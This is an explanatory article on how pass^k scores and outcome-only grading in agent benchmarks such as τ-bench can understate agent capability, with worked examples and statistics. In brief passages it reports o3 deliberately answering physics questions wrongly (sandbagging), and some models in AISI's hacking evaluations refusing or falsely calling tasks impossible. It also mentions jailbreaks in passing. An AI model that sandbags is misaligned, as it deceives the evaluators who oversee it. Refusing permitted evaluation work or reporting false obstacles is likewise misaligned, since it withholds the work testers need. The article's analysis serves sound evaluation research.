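# How pass^k scores can understate what an AI agent can do

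## What an agent's score measures, and what it can miss

An AI agent is a language model that reads an instruction, then repeatedly calls tools, such as database queries, and reads the results until it finishes the task or reaches a limit. Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with agreed marking rules. Most agent benchmarks mark each attempt as a pass or a fail. In 2024 the company Sierra released τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, and the metric pass^k, which credits an agent with a task only if it succeeds in all of k separate attempts. Researchers who later read records of failed attempts found that many failures came from errors in the tests. A pass^k score can therefore understate what an agent can do. The size of the understatement depends on why the attempts failed, which the score does not record.

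### One task, from instruction to grade

In an invented task, Dana wants to return a $60 kettle and a $40 lamp bought from an online shop ten days ago. The lamp's box is open. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original card within 30 days, less 10% for any opened item, so the right refund is $60 plus $36, or $96.

A second language model, called the simulated user, plays Dana, the customer, from instructions that the agent never sees. The instructions include Dana's email address, Dana's wish to return both items, and the fact about the lamp, which the simulated user should mention only if the agent asks.

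The agent consists of a model and a scaffold. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which runs agents on several benchmarks, defines a scaffold as the prompts, tools and control logic that let a language model solve benchmark tasks. For Dana's task, the scaffold supplies the shop's policy, four tools (find a customer, open an order, issue a refund, hand over to a human) and a limit of 20 tool calls. The harness is the software outside the agent that sets up the shop's database, starts the conversation, records it and grades the result. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the scaffold an "agent harness" and the testing software an "evaluation harness", so "harness" on its own can mean either.

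A trial is one run of the agent on the task. In a good trial the agent asks for Dana's email address, opens the order, asks whether either box is open, quotes $96, waits for a yes and calls the refund tool. The transcript, or log, contains the instructions, the messages, every tool call and its result, and the grade.

When the conversation ends, the harness grades the trial only by comparing the shop's database with the answer key, the end state that the benchmark counts as correct. Here the key lists a single refund of $96 to Dana's card. Under this method, called outcome-only scoring, the trial passes if the database matches the key, whatever happened during the conversation.

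Checking the database is a good way to grade an agent that books flights. The agent may tell a customer that a flight is booked, but as Anthropic points out, what matters is whether the reservation exists. The check is also easy and leaves little room for argument. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the method is simple and scalable, but they object that a single pass-or-fail score leaves out the actions, tool calls and reasoning that produced the result.

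### Five ways to get the same fail

Dana's task can go wrong in at least five ways, and the harness records the same grade for each.

| Cause | What happens in the trial | Refund in the database | Refund in the answer key | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the skill | It takes 10% off both items, in every trial | $90 | $96 | Fail |
| The model has the skill but uses it unreliably | It forgets to ask about opened boxes, in three trials out of ten | $100 | $96 | Fail |
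| The scaffold or budget stops it | The scaffold cuts the policy short, and the rule on opened items never reaches the model | $100 | $96 | Fail |
| The model refuses | It declines to handle a payment and ends the conversation | None | $96 | Fail |
| The test is wrong | It refunds the right amount, but the key's author forgot the deduction | $96 | $100 | Fail |

Two of the rows end with the same $100 refund, so even someone who checked the final database as well as the grade could not tell a model that forgot the rule from one that never received it. A limit of five tool calls instead of 20 might stop the agent before it reached the refund tool, which would leave the same database as a refusal.

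Refusals can be common. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 6,390 trials in which agents using nine models attempted 71 hacking exercises, ten times each. In its longer account of the study, AISI reports that one model did not engage with the exercise in at least 30% of its trials. It repeated variants of an apology for hundreds of messages, typically through the tool meant for submitting answers. The testers concluded that they could not say whether the model was able to solve the exercises it had not attempted. Other models worked for a while, then stopped and claimed the task was impossible or asked for help. Those trials are harder to classify because the model may or may not have been close to a solution.

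A model may also deliberately underperform without saying so, which is known as sandbagging. Kirgis and colleagues list sandbagging among the causes of scores that are too low. They give the example of OpenAI's o3, which reasoned in one test that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should get them wrong on purpose.

It can also be hard to tell a weak model from a bad scaffold. AISI instructed the models, through its scaffold, to call a tool in every turn, but two agents did so less than half the time. The models may have followed instructions poorly, or the prompt may not have suited them. The testers thought that changing the prompts might raise the rate, but they had not tested this.

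A test can mark a correct result wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task from the successor to τ-bench in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The trial counted as a failure, although Anthropic says the customer got a better solution than the one in the answer key. Whether the key was at fault is debatable, since an airline might not want its agents to look for loopholes.

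More trials help with part of the problem. If the agent passes Dana's task seven times out of ten, it evidently has the skill. But zero passes out of ten could equally mean that the agent lacks the skill, that the scaffold always cuts its attempts short, that it consistently refuses, or that the answer key is wrong. Anthropic advises that when a leading model never passes a task across many trials, the task is most often broken. This rule of thumb is based on experience, without supporting figures, and it would mislead on a task that is simply very hard.

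A reader can tell most of the remaining cases apart from the transcript. A refusal appears in plain words, and a truncated policy is visible if the log includes everything the model received. To find a wrong answer key, someone has to compare the key with the policy. The transcript can't show whether a model that got the sum wrong would have got it right with a better prompt, so a tester has to change the prompt and run the task again. AISI acknowledges this limit in its own study, saying its data do not show which of the problems different prompting or a different agent design would have solved.

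### Capability, reliability and performance in one setup

Capability is what a model can do under good conditions. Reliability is how often it does so when the conditions stay the same. Performance in a particular setup is the success rate a tester records with one scaffold, one prompt, one budget and one set of answer keys. A benchmark score always measures performance in a setup, and people use it to draw conclusions about capability or reliability.

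*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) proposes that a model has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The paper gives the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He will make mistakes in a badly lit room, but he still has the ability. The prompt and the scaffold can affect a language model's performance in the same way, so a failure does not prove that the ability is absent. A success can also mislead, since Kevin might have memorised these particular vases. In Dana's case, an agent that forgets the deduction passes if the key wrongly lists $100.

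Because that definition includes the word "reliably", capability cannot be cleanly separated from reliability. A program that printed random text would, once in a very long while, produce a correct refund, but nobody would say it could do the job. How much reliability to require depends on the ability. Harding and Sharadin note that for harmful abilities, such as producing hate speech, a single situation in which the model does it may be enough to cause concern.

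Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, separate lost capability from lost reliability by counting successes. They add everyday nuisances to an agent's surroundings, such as a misleading email or a tool that fails without explanation. If the agent then never solves a task in repeated attempts, they treat this as lost capability, and if it solves the task on some attempts, as lost reliability. This is practical, but it only works when the test is sound. On Dana's task with the wrong key, a flawless agent would score zero every time, and this method would count that as lost capability.

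An average success rate doesn't show how reliable an agent is. Suppose two agents each pass half of all their trials on ten tasks. Agent A always passes five of the tasks and always fails the other five, while agent B passes every task half the time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes a measure that distinguishes them. It averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's trials that succeed. Agent A scores 1, because p is always 1 or 0, and agent B scores 0, because p is always 0.5. An agent that failed every trial would also score 1. The measure reflects only whether outcomes repeat, so it is of little use without a success rate.

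*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compares models that receive an instruction all at once with models that receive it over several turns of conversation. In the conversations, the best and worst runs on the same instruction differed by 50 percentage points on average. Models performed worse in conversation, and the paper attributes most of the drop to this unreliability and less to a loss of "aptitude", its nearest term for capability.

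In Anthropic's usage, testing "an agent" means testing the model and the scaffold together, so the score reflects both. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) says that testers who want to compare models should hold the scaffold fixed or match it closely. If they tune it separately for each model, they are comparing whole systems. The same limit can be a flaw or a fair condition, depending on the claim being tested. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a hacking test with a tight token budget (a cap on how much text the model may process). If the test is supposed to show what the model can do in general, the budget distorts the result. If it is supposed to measure that model with that scaffold and budget, the score is accurate, but it is uncertain how well it carries over to real use.

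If the shop adds one line to the scaffold's prompt, "ask whether any item has been opened", and the agent goes from passing seven attempts in ten to passing all ten, then the model could do the task all along. The 70% was still an accurate measurement of the agent in its old setup.

### Two senses of under-elicitation

Evaluators call the effort to bring out a model's abilities "elicitation". AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques, including improving prompts, providing tools such as a command line, selecting from several candidate answers, and adding a scaffold that guides the model through the task. A test under-elicits a model when it draws out less than the model can do.

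In the narrow sense, under-elicitation means too little effort to draw out what the model can do, such as a poor prompt, a missing tool, or a small budget. AISI's transcript study uses this sense, listing "under-elicitation" and "bugs" as separate reasons to distrust pass rates. In the broad sense, under-elicitation covers any fault outside the model that lowers its score. Kirgis and colleagues use this sense when they name three sources of under-elicitation in τ-bench's airline tasks: errors in the simulated database, answer keys that contradict the policy, and ambiguous instructions to the simulated user. Improving the agent would not fix any of these. The literature often mixes the two senses, sometimes even within one circle of researchers. Cozmin Ududec of AISI, for example, worked on both studies.

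The different senses of "under-elicited" call for different fixes. Adding a line to the prompt changes the agent, while correcting an answer key from $100 to $96 changes only the test. A reader who takes the word narrowly will expect better prompting to recover the missing points. If the answer keys were wrong, better prompting can do so only by teaching the agent to reproduce the errors.

### Why an underestimate matters

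Safety evaluators run agents on hacking or chemistry tasks to judge whether a model could help someone do serious harm. For them, a score that is too low is the dangerous error, because the people they worry about don't have to use the evaluator's prompt or scaffold. AISI warns that weak elicitation can hide what skilled or malicious users might achieve, and cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Refusals offer limited reassurance because, as Harding and Sharadin point out, "jailbreak" prompts get models to answer requests that they normally refuse. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on how to measure models' tendencies, also warns against confusing a model's propensity (what it is inclined to do) with its capability (what it is able to do).

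For a company that deploys agents, such as the shop, a refusal is a real failure, since Dana gets no money back, and so is a lapse in three trials out of ten. A wrong answer key doesn't affect the agent's work for the shop, but it may lead the shop to turn down an agent that would have worked well, or to pay for a more expensive one. The faults that AISI found can change how candidates rank, because refusals and missing tool calls were frequent in some models and nearly absent in others. The shop also needs more than a good average, because a customer claiming a refund does not get ten trials.

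## 2024: τ-bench and the pass^k metric

Sierra sells AI agents that talk to other companies' customers. In June 2024 its researchers released τ-bench, a "tool-agent-user" benchmark, to test whether agents could deal with people and keep to a company's rules. Yao, Shinn and colleagues argue in *τ-bench* (2024) that existing benchmarks tested neither. Most earlier benchmarks gave the agent all the information at the start, but a customer-service agent has to get it from the customer a piece at a time and look up the rest. Sierra's launch post, *τ-Bench*, adds that a company needs its agent to behave consistently across millions of conversations. The researchers devised pass^k to measure this consistency.

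### The parts of a task

τ-bench covers two businesses, an online shop and an airline.

| | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Customers on file | 500 | 500 |
| What the business sells | 50 products | 300 flights |
| Purchases on file | 1,000 orders | 2,000 reservations |
| Tools that change the database | 7 | 6 |
| Other tools | 8 | 7 |
| Tasks | 115 | 50 |

The agent can read and change the databases only through the tools, which are short Python functions. Its prompt includes a policy document. The tools enforce some of the policy's rules. For example, a tool returns an error if the agent tries to use a payment method that the customer does not have on file. The agent has to apply the other rules itself. The airline's free baggage allowance, for instance, varies with membership tier and cabin class, and the agent has to work out how many bags the customer must pay for and enter the number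 in the booking tool.

GPT-4 serves as the simulated user. It receives the agent's messages but not the agent's tool calls, and it determines when the conversation ends. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the paper, reports experiments in which an agent could take at most 30 actions per task, counting both messages and tool calls.

The grade, or reward, is the product of two checks:

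r = r_action × r_output

The first check gives 1 if the final database is identical to the one in the answer key, and 0 otherwise. The second gives 1 if the agent's messages contain every piece of text that the key lists, such as a price the customer asked about. If either check gives 0, the product is 0, so the agent gets no credit for finishing part of a task.

### Returning a water bottle

In one retail task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The simulated user must mention both requests together. If the shop can do only one, Mei prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know how much each would save. The instruction also describes Mei as "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

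The task is difficult because the shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The agent has to notice that it can't do both, look up the cheapest bed and chair, and work out how much money each option would give back. Returning the bottle would give Mei $54.04 and the exchange would save $41.64, so the agent should return the bottle and leave the other two items alone.

The answer key lists one change to the database, which is returning the bottle with a refund to a particular credit card. It also lists two pieces of text the agent must mention, "54.04" and "41.64". The agent can look up anything and hold the conversation in any order. It fails if it exchanges the bed and chair, or if it returns the bottle but never mentions the $41.64 or rounds it to $42.

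The policy requires the customer's confirmation before a return, but an agent that returned the right bottle without asking would still pass. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 "might be a necessary but not sufficient condition" for a successful conversation.

Every successful conversation matches the key only if the task has a single right ending. The instruction in Mei's task doesn't specify how Mei wants to receive the refund, but the key names one card. The task therefore has a single right ending only if Mei's account or the shop's policy allows no other refund method.

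### How to calculate pass^k and pass@k

The older metric, pass@k, comes from tests of code generation. It is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the standard way to estimate it. It suits programming because a developer can ask for ten versions of a program, test them all automatically and keep one that works.

A shop has no automatic test to pick the right refund from several attempts, and each attempt moves real money. Yao and colleagues therefore defined pass^k as the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks.

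The obvious way to measure this is to run each task exactly k times and count the tasks with a perfect record. A tester gets more from the same data by running n trials, where n is at least k, and considering every group of k trials that could be drawn from them. If c of the n trials succeeded, the estimates are:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

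Here C(n, k) is the number of groups of k trials that can be chosen from n, and C(c, k) is the number of those groups that contain only successes, which is zero when c is smaller than k. The second formula is 1 minus the share of groups that contain only failures.

Suppose an agent passes a task in six of eight trials. Both trials succeeded in 15 of the 28 possible pairs, so pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. Both failed in only one pair, so pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%. The gap between the two scores is wider for larger groups of trials.

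| k | Groups of k trials | All succeeded | pass^k | All failed | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 75% | 2 | 75% |
| 2 | 28 | 15 | 54% | 1 | 96% |
| 4 | 70 | 15 | 21% | 0 | 100% |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 100% |

Pass^k and pass@k both equal the ordinary success rate when k = 1. With k = 8, a task that has both successes and failures among its eight trials scores 0% on pass^k and 100% on pass@k.

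Raising the success rate to the power k, instead of counting, gives too high a score. For k = 4 it gives 0.75⁴, or 32%, instead of 21%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this shortcut amounts to drawing k trials from the pool and putting each one back before the next draw, so the same successful trial can count more than once.

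Suppose an agent passes a task half the time, so that its true pass^2 is 25%, and is run on two trials. The shortcut gives 100% if both trials succeed, which happens a quarter of the time, 25% if only one succeeds, which happens half the time, and 0% if neither does. These average to 37.5%. The counting formula gives 100% if both trials succeed and 0% otherwise, which averages to the correct 25%. For pass@k, the same shortcut underestimates the true value, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* reports that the gap does not fully close even when the number of samples is more than five times k.

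The counting formula is right on average, but it can be far off for any one task. An agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time has a 10% chance of passing it eight times in a row, but with only eight trials, the estimate of pass^8 for that task must be either 0% or 100%. Averaging over 115 tasks removes much of this noise, so the benchmark's overall pass^8 is more reliable than the pass^8 of a single task.

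Both formulas also assume that the trials are independent, meaning that one result doesn't affect the next. Every trial of a τ-bench task uses the same instruction and starting database, and only the wording produced by the two models varies. Yao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 1 for the simulated user and 0 for the agent, so most of the variation between trials probably began with the simulated user's phrasing. In these experiments, pass^k largely measured whether an agent could handle the same request phrased in different ways.

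In τ-bench, all eight trials behind a pass^8 score have the same customer, with the same order and preferences. Sierra's launch post read the score more broadly, taking a pass^8 of about 25% to mean a 25% chance of resolving eight cases of the same issue "with different customers". Eight real customers with the same problem would also differ in their orders and accounts, which could make resolving all eight cases either harder or easier.

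### The scores in 2024

Yao and colleagues tested 12 models, running each task at least three times for their main results. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, had the highest single-trial success rates, at 61.2% on retail and 35.2% on airline. GPT-4 Turbo reached 57.7% and 32.4%, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached 44.2% and 34.7%. Meta's Llama 3 70B scored below 15% on both.

GPT-4o's score on the retail tasks fell below 25% over eight trials. If it had had the same 61.2% chance of passing every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. If it had always passed some tasks and always failed the rest, its pass^8 would have stayed at 61.2%. The actual figure lies between the two, so GPT-4o must have passed some tasks almost every time and others much less often. Because success rates can vary this much between tasks, a tester has to calculate pass^k for each task before averaging. Milletarì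 and Kundu point out that raising the overall success rate to the power k generally gives a different quantity.

One experiment suggests that the retail and airline tasks tested rather different things. Yao and colleagues reran the tasks without the policy document in the agent's prompt. GPT-4o's score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8% on retail, but from 33.2% to 10.8% on airline. The retail rules are close to common sense, and an agent could guess most of them. The airline rules are more arbitrary, so success there depends much more on reading the document, and presumably on the answer keys matching it.

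Scores soon rose. Ecosyste.ms' *Code and Data for Tau-Bench*, a copy of the project's notes from late 2024, lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 69.2% on retail for one trial and 46.2% for four, and at 46.0% and 22.5% on airline. Less than a year after the benchmark's launch, Sierra reported that the best models were scoring above 80% on retail in a single trial.

Researchers still use the metric, on much harder tests. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on 507 business tasks, 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single trials, and its pass^20 was 47.5%. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 trials but only 11% of them every time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes pass^k as a pessimistic bound on what a model can do. Some pessimism is useful to a shop choosing an agent, provided it comes from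 the agent's errors and not from mistakes in the test.

### One correct ending per task

Each task has a single answer key, so the reward is accurate only if the instruction allows just one correct outcome. If Mei's instruction did not say which request to prefer, the agent could reasonably return the bottle in one trial and exchange the furniture in the next. The harness would mark one of the two trials as a failure, and the pass^k score would make the agent look unreliable.

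Yao and colleagues called this the key challenge in writing the tasks. They drafted each instruction, ran a trial with an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo, read the transcript and reworded anything unclear, repeating the process until they were certain that no ambiguity remained. In their example, an instruction omits the user's payment preference, so the simulated user might name a different card each time. To write the answer keys, they could copy the agent's actions from a transcript and correct them, which was easier than starting from scratch.

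They then ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected every task it rarely or never passed. This is a sensible way to look for broken tasks, and Anthropic's later rule of thumb about tasks with no successes follows the same logic.

However, this method can miss flawed tasks. Suppose an instruction doesn't specify which of two cards should receive a refund, and the simulated user picks each about half the time. An otherwise perfect agent would pass about 20 of 40 trials. A reviewer looking for tasks with little or no success would have no reason to examine this one, although its pass^8 would be close to zero.

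Copying the keys from an agent's transcript brings another risk. If GPT-4 Turbo misread a rule and the person editing the key missed the mistake, the agent would match the wrong key in trial after trial. The task would look easy, and a better agent that read the rule correctly would fail it. Yao and colleagues mention "some element of implicit bias" from using GPT-4 Turbo to tune the instructions, but they do not describe this case. Their account of the 40-trial inspection covers only the retail tasks. The airline tasks have a more complicated policy, so there are more chances to make a mistake when writing their keys.

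### What the authors found in the failed trials

To find out why agents failed, Yao and colleagues took one GPT-4o trial for each of the 115 retail tasks and read the transcripts of the 40 that failed. They attributed four failures to typos or ambiguities in the user instructions, which they corrected, and the other 36 to the agent.

| What the agent did wrong | Trials | Share of the 36 | Example |
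|---|---|---|---|
| Put wrong details in a tool call | 12 | 33.3% | Chose a lamp that did not fit the customer's wishes |
| Gave wrong information, or left it out | 8 | 22.2% | Did not give a tracking number the customer wanted |
| Took the wrong kind of action | 9 | 25.0% | Exchanged one item first, which blocked a second exchange |
| Finished only part of the request | 7 | 19.4% | Checked one order for a wrong address when the customer meant all of them |

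On this reading, the test was mostly sound. If the four faulty instructions had been clear and GPT-4o had passed those tasks, its score in this sample would have risen from 65% to 69%, and most of the failures would still be the agent's. But the four faults remained after all the rewording, which suggests the earlier checks had missed them. The review also could only find faults in tasks that GPT-4o happened to fail in that one trial.

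Two of the agent's failures also involved the simulated user. In the lamp task, the customer wanted a less bright lamp, preferably one with an AC adapter. The agent recommended the wrong one, and the simulated user approved it without checking. In the exchange task, the customer wanted to swap "a couple of items", and the policy told the agent to collect them all before calling the tool. The agent exchanged one item straight away. The simulated user had agreed to this without knowing that the shop would then refuse the second exchange. Blaming the agent seems fair in both cases, since it had the product data and the policy, which a real customer would not have had.

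For the conference version, Yao and colleagues also checked how often the simulated user was at fault when airline tasks failed. They tested four versions of the simulated user. The first just replied, the second wrote out its reasoning first, the third had another model check each reply, and the fourth revised its replies until the checker accepted them. They read 50 failed trials for each version, with GPT-4o as the agent. They attributed 2% to 4% of the failures to the simulated user, 88% to 98% to the agent, and the rest to other causes.

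These figures are better evidence that the simulated user was reliable than that the answer keys were correct. The authors sorted the failures into "agent", "user" and "other", with no group for a wrong key. For the plain simulated user, they put 98% of failures under "agent" and none under "other". Yet Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, original)* now lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as having known faults in their grading or specification. The two counts do not strictly contradict each other, because an agent can fail a flawed task through its own mistake. Still, if nearly half the tasks had faults, it is surprising that all 50 failures were attributed to the agent or the simulated user. A reader who starts from the key and looks for where the agent departed from it will tend to find an error by the agent, whether or not the key is right.

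### The limits they admitted

Yao and colleagues acknowledged that τ-bench's instructions might still contain typos or ambiguities, and that the simulated user might reason badly, forget part of a long conversation or stray from its instruction. They suggested checking more systematically that each task has a unique outcome, and adding measures of success, such as having a language model check whether the agent followed particular rules. They also said that writing the tasks is difficult because it requires a deep understanding of both the business and the agents.

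The project later added a tool that uses a language model to read failed trials and assign the fault to the user, the agent or the environment. According to the project's page, the tool can make mistakes. Sierra also publicly asked for improvements to the benchmark.

τ-bench partly defends its simulated user by arguing that real customers also vary in skill and knowledge, and that an agent has to cope with all of them. This is convincing for the lamp, where a careful agent would have protected a careless customer. It is less convincing when the simulated user departs from its instructions. If a real customer asks for the blue bottle, the shop should send the blue bottle, even if the customer meant to ask for the red one. In τ-bench, the answer key would still list the red bottle, and the agent would fail for doing what the customer asked.

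## What repeated trials do to an error in the test

Suppose the simulated user asks for the wrong bottle in one trial out of five. An agent that makes no mistakes of its own would still fail those trials, and would pass eight in a row only 17% of the time.

Suppose a fault in the test occurs independently of what the agent does and always turns a success into a failure. Let p be the chance that the agent succeeds in a trial where the test works as intended, and let q be the chance that a trial is free of the fault. The agent then passes a trial with probability pq and all k trials with probability (pq)^k, compared with p^k on a sound test. The fault therefore multiplies the task's pass^k by q^k, whatever the value of p.

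### Permanent and intermittent faults

A permanent fault, such as the wrong answer key in Dana's task, affects every trial, so q = 0. If a share f of the tasks have permanent faults, a correct agent scores zero on them, and its pass^k cannot exceed 1 − f for any k. Extra trials do not increase this loss. If the agent is equally good at the flawed and the sound tasks, the faults reduce pass^1 and pass^8 by the same proportion, f.

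An intermittent fault in the test affects only some trials. The simulated user might forget a detail, a database call might time out, or a language model acting as grader might mark the same answer inconsistently. Because pass^k requires every trial to succeed, running more trials makes it more likely that one of these faults will fail an agent that would otherwise have passed.

| k | Share of the task's pass^k lost, q = 0.95 | q = 0.8 | q = 0.5 |
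|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 14% | 49% | 88% |
| 5 | 23% | 67% | 97% |
| 8 | 34% | 83% | 99.6% |

A fault in one trial out of 20 barely shows in an average success rate, but it removes a third of the task's pass^8.

Pass@k, by contrast, needs only one successful trial, so with an intermittent fault it becomes 1 − (1 − pq)^k. For p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, the fault lowers pass@1 from 90% to 72% and pass^5 from 59% to 19%, but pass@5 only from almost 100% to 99.8%. A permanent fault makes every trial fail, so pass@k has the same ceiling as pass^k, 1 − f.

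### Ten tasks with both kinds of fault

In a hypothetical benchmark of ten tasks, six are sound, two have wrong answer keys, and two have a simulated user that misstates the request in one trial out of five. The agent succeeds in 95% of sound trials on every task. The measured pass^k is then 0.6 × 0.95^k + 0.2 × 0.76^k, where 0.76 is 0.95 × 0.8.

| k | pass^k on a sound test | Measured pass^k | Points lost to wrong keys | Points lost to the simulated user | Measured pass@k |
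|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 72.2% | 19.0 | 3.8 | 72.2% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 60.2% | 17.1 | 8.4 | 79.7% |
| 5 | 77.4% | 51.5% | 15.5 | 10.4 | 80.0% |
| 8 | 66.3% | 42.0% | 13.3 | 11.0 | 80.0% |

At k = 1, the wrong answer keys lower the score by five times as many points as the simulated user does, so a tester who looks only at single trials would fix the keys first. By k = 8, the two lower it by nearly the same amount. The loss from the wrong keys shrinks because the agent has its own 5% error rate, so even with correct keys it would be less likely to pass those tasks in all eight trials than in one. Pass@k levels off at 80% because the agent can't pass the two tasks with wrong keys, however many times it tries.

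### Inconsistent agent or inconsistent test

One agent succeeds in 80% of trials on a sound test. Another never errs, but works with a simulated user that spoils 20% of its trials. Both pass a trial with probability 0.8, so both have a pass^5 of 33% and a pass^8 of 17%. More trials would only give a better estimate of pq, the agent's chance of success (p) times the chance that the test doesn't spoil the trial (q). Comparing scores across different values of k doesn't separate p from q either, because each score is an average of (pq)^k over the tasks and so depends only on their product.

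Researchers nevertheless tend to attribute variation between trials to the agent. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, a pass^k far below pass@k suggests that success depends heavily on random exploration. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), which proposes running every task five times, calls a pass that holds in one run out of five "luck recorded as competence". That may often be right, but a flawless agent would also pass only one trial in five if the simulated user gave it the wrong request in the other four.

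The same problem affects a more elaborate statistic. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) splits the variation in results into differences between tasks, which it attributes to difficulty, and differences between trials of the same task, which it attributes to the agent's inconsistency. Under this scheme, a wrong answer key would make a task look hard, and an erratic simulated user would make the agent look inconsistent. Permanent faults can even make an agent look more consistent, because it fails the affected tasks every time. This may partly explain why Rabanser and colleagues found that excluding the flawed tasks from τ-bench's airline set raised accuracy but did not reliably improve consistency.

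A tester can't separate p from q using the grades alone. The tester can run a scripted agent that carries out the correct solution in the same harness. Its p is 1 by construction, so any failures come from the test. Writing the script is easy when the task is a fixed series of tool calls, and harder when the script has to hold a conversation. The tester can also repair the suspected fault and run the original agent again.

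A reviewer can also estimate p by reading the transcripts, discarding the trials in which a fault occurred, and taking the success rate in the rest. The reviewer has to check the passes as well as the failures. Suppose an agent passes six trials out of ten, and the reviewer finds a simulated-user error in two of the four failures. Dropping those two gives 6/8, or 75%. If the simulated user also erred in three of the passes, only five fault-free trials remain, three of them passes, and the rate is 60%. Faults may also depend on the agent. An agent that asks many questions gives the simulated user more chances to make a mistake, so its fault-free trials could be the shorter, easier ones.

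Changing a part of the test while keeping the agent fixed shows how much the score depends on that part. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, did this for 38 tasks in which an agent advises a simulated client on subjects such as mortgages or labour law. Claude Opus 4.6 normally plays the client and also judges the result. They gave both roles to other models and reran three agents, with these Pass^3 scores:

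| Client and judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro as agent | GPT-5.4 as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 65.8% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.2% | 57.9% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 34.2% | 47.4% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell by almost half even though the agent hadn't changed. Ye and colleagues attribute the shifts to differences in how quickly the clients release information and how lenient the judges are. They swapped both roles at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss came from each. It also doesn't establish which client is the most realistic, so the lower scores may be the fairer ones.

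Results from several agents on the same task can point to a permanent fault, but someone has to read the task to confirm it. In one Claw-Eval task, a to-do list contains items due on days that the calendar shows as full, and the agent should notice the conflict and propose new dates. None of 14 models passed it in any of three trials. A tester following Anthropic's rule of thumb would suspect a broken task, but Ye and colleagues included the conflict deliberately, and the grader rewards an agent for dealing with it.

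### When one trial affects another

All of these figures assume that faults affect each trial independently. But if a tester starts eight trials at the same moment, a server outage may ruin all of them or none. If each trial has an 80% chance of avoiding a fault, the chance that all eight avoid one is 17% when faults are independent and 80% when all eight trials share them. In practice, some faults are shared and some are not. If faults are shared in half of all batches and independent in the other half, the chance is 48%.

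Shared faults therefore lower pass^k less, on average, than independent faults of the same frequency, but they make any single measurement less reliable. A batch run during the outage looks the same as one with a permanent fault, while a batch run the day before shows no fault. Spreading trials over several days would distinguish a temporary outage from a permanent fault.

Agents can also cause correlation between trials. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, and list the remaining causes of variation, including rounding in the model's arithmetic and the load on the provider's servers. Trials that run at the same time share that load. Leftover data is another risk, for example when the harness fails to reset an order that an earlier trial refunded. Claw-Eval reduces this risk by giving each trial a fresh, isolated environment. Milletarì and Kundu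 assume independent trials in their formulas for the error of pass^k and leave dependent trials to future work.

### The sampling error of pass^k

Even with a perfect test, a pass^k score from a few trials of a few tasks is imprecise. Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance of the counting estimate for one task. If s is the task's true success rate and n the number of trials, the variance is

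Σ w_r × (s^(2k − r) − s^(2k)), summed over r = 1 to k

Here w_r is the chance that two groups of k trials, drawn at random from the n, have exactly r trials in common. The overlap matters because the results of groups that share trials are not independent. When n = k there is only one group, and the variance reduces to s^k × (1 − s^k).

The table applies the formula to benchmarks where every task has an 80% success rate, so the true pass^5 is 33%. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one.

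| Number of tasks | Standard error, 5 trials per task | 8 trials | 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.8 points | 10.5 | 6.1 |
| 50 | 6.6 points | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| 115 | 4.4 points | 3.1 | 1.8 |

With 50 tasks and five trials each, the difference between two agents has a standard error of about 9 points, so a 15-point lead could easily be luck. Each task also has a larger effect on the score when a benchmark is small. Claude Opus 4.6 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 2.6 points on Claw-Eval's 38 advice tasks, which is a difference of one task.

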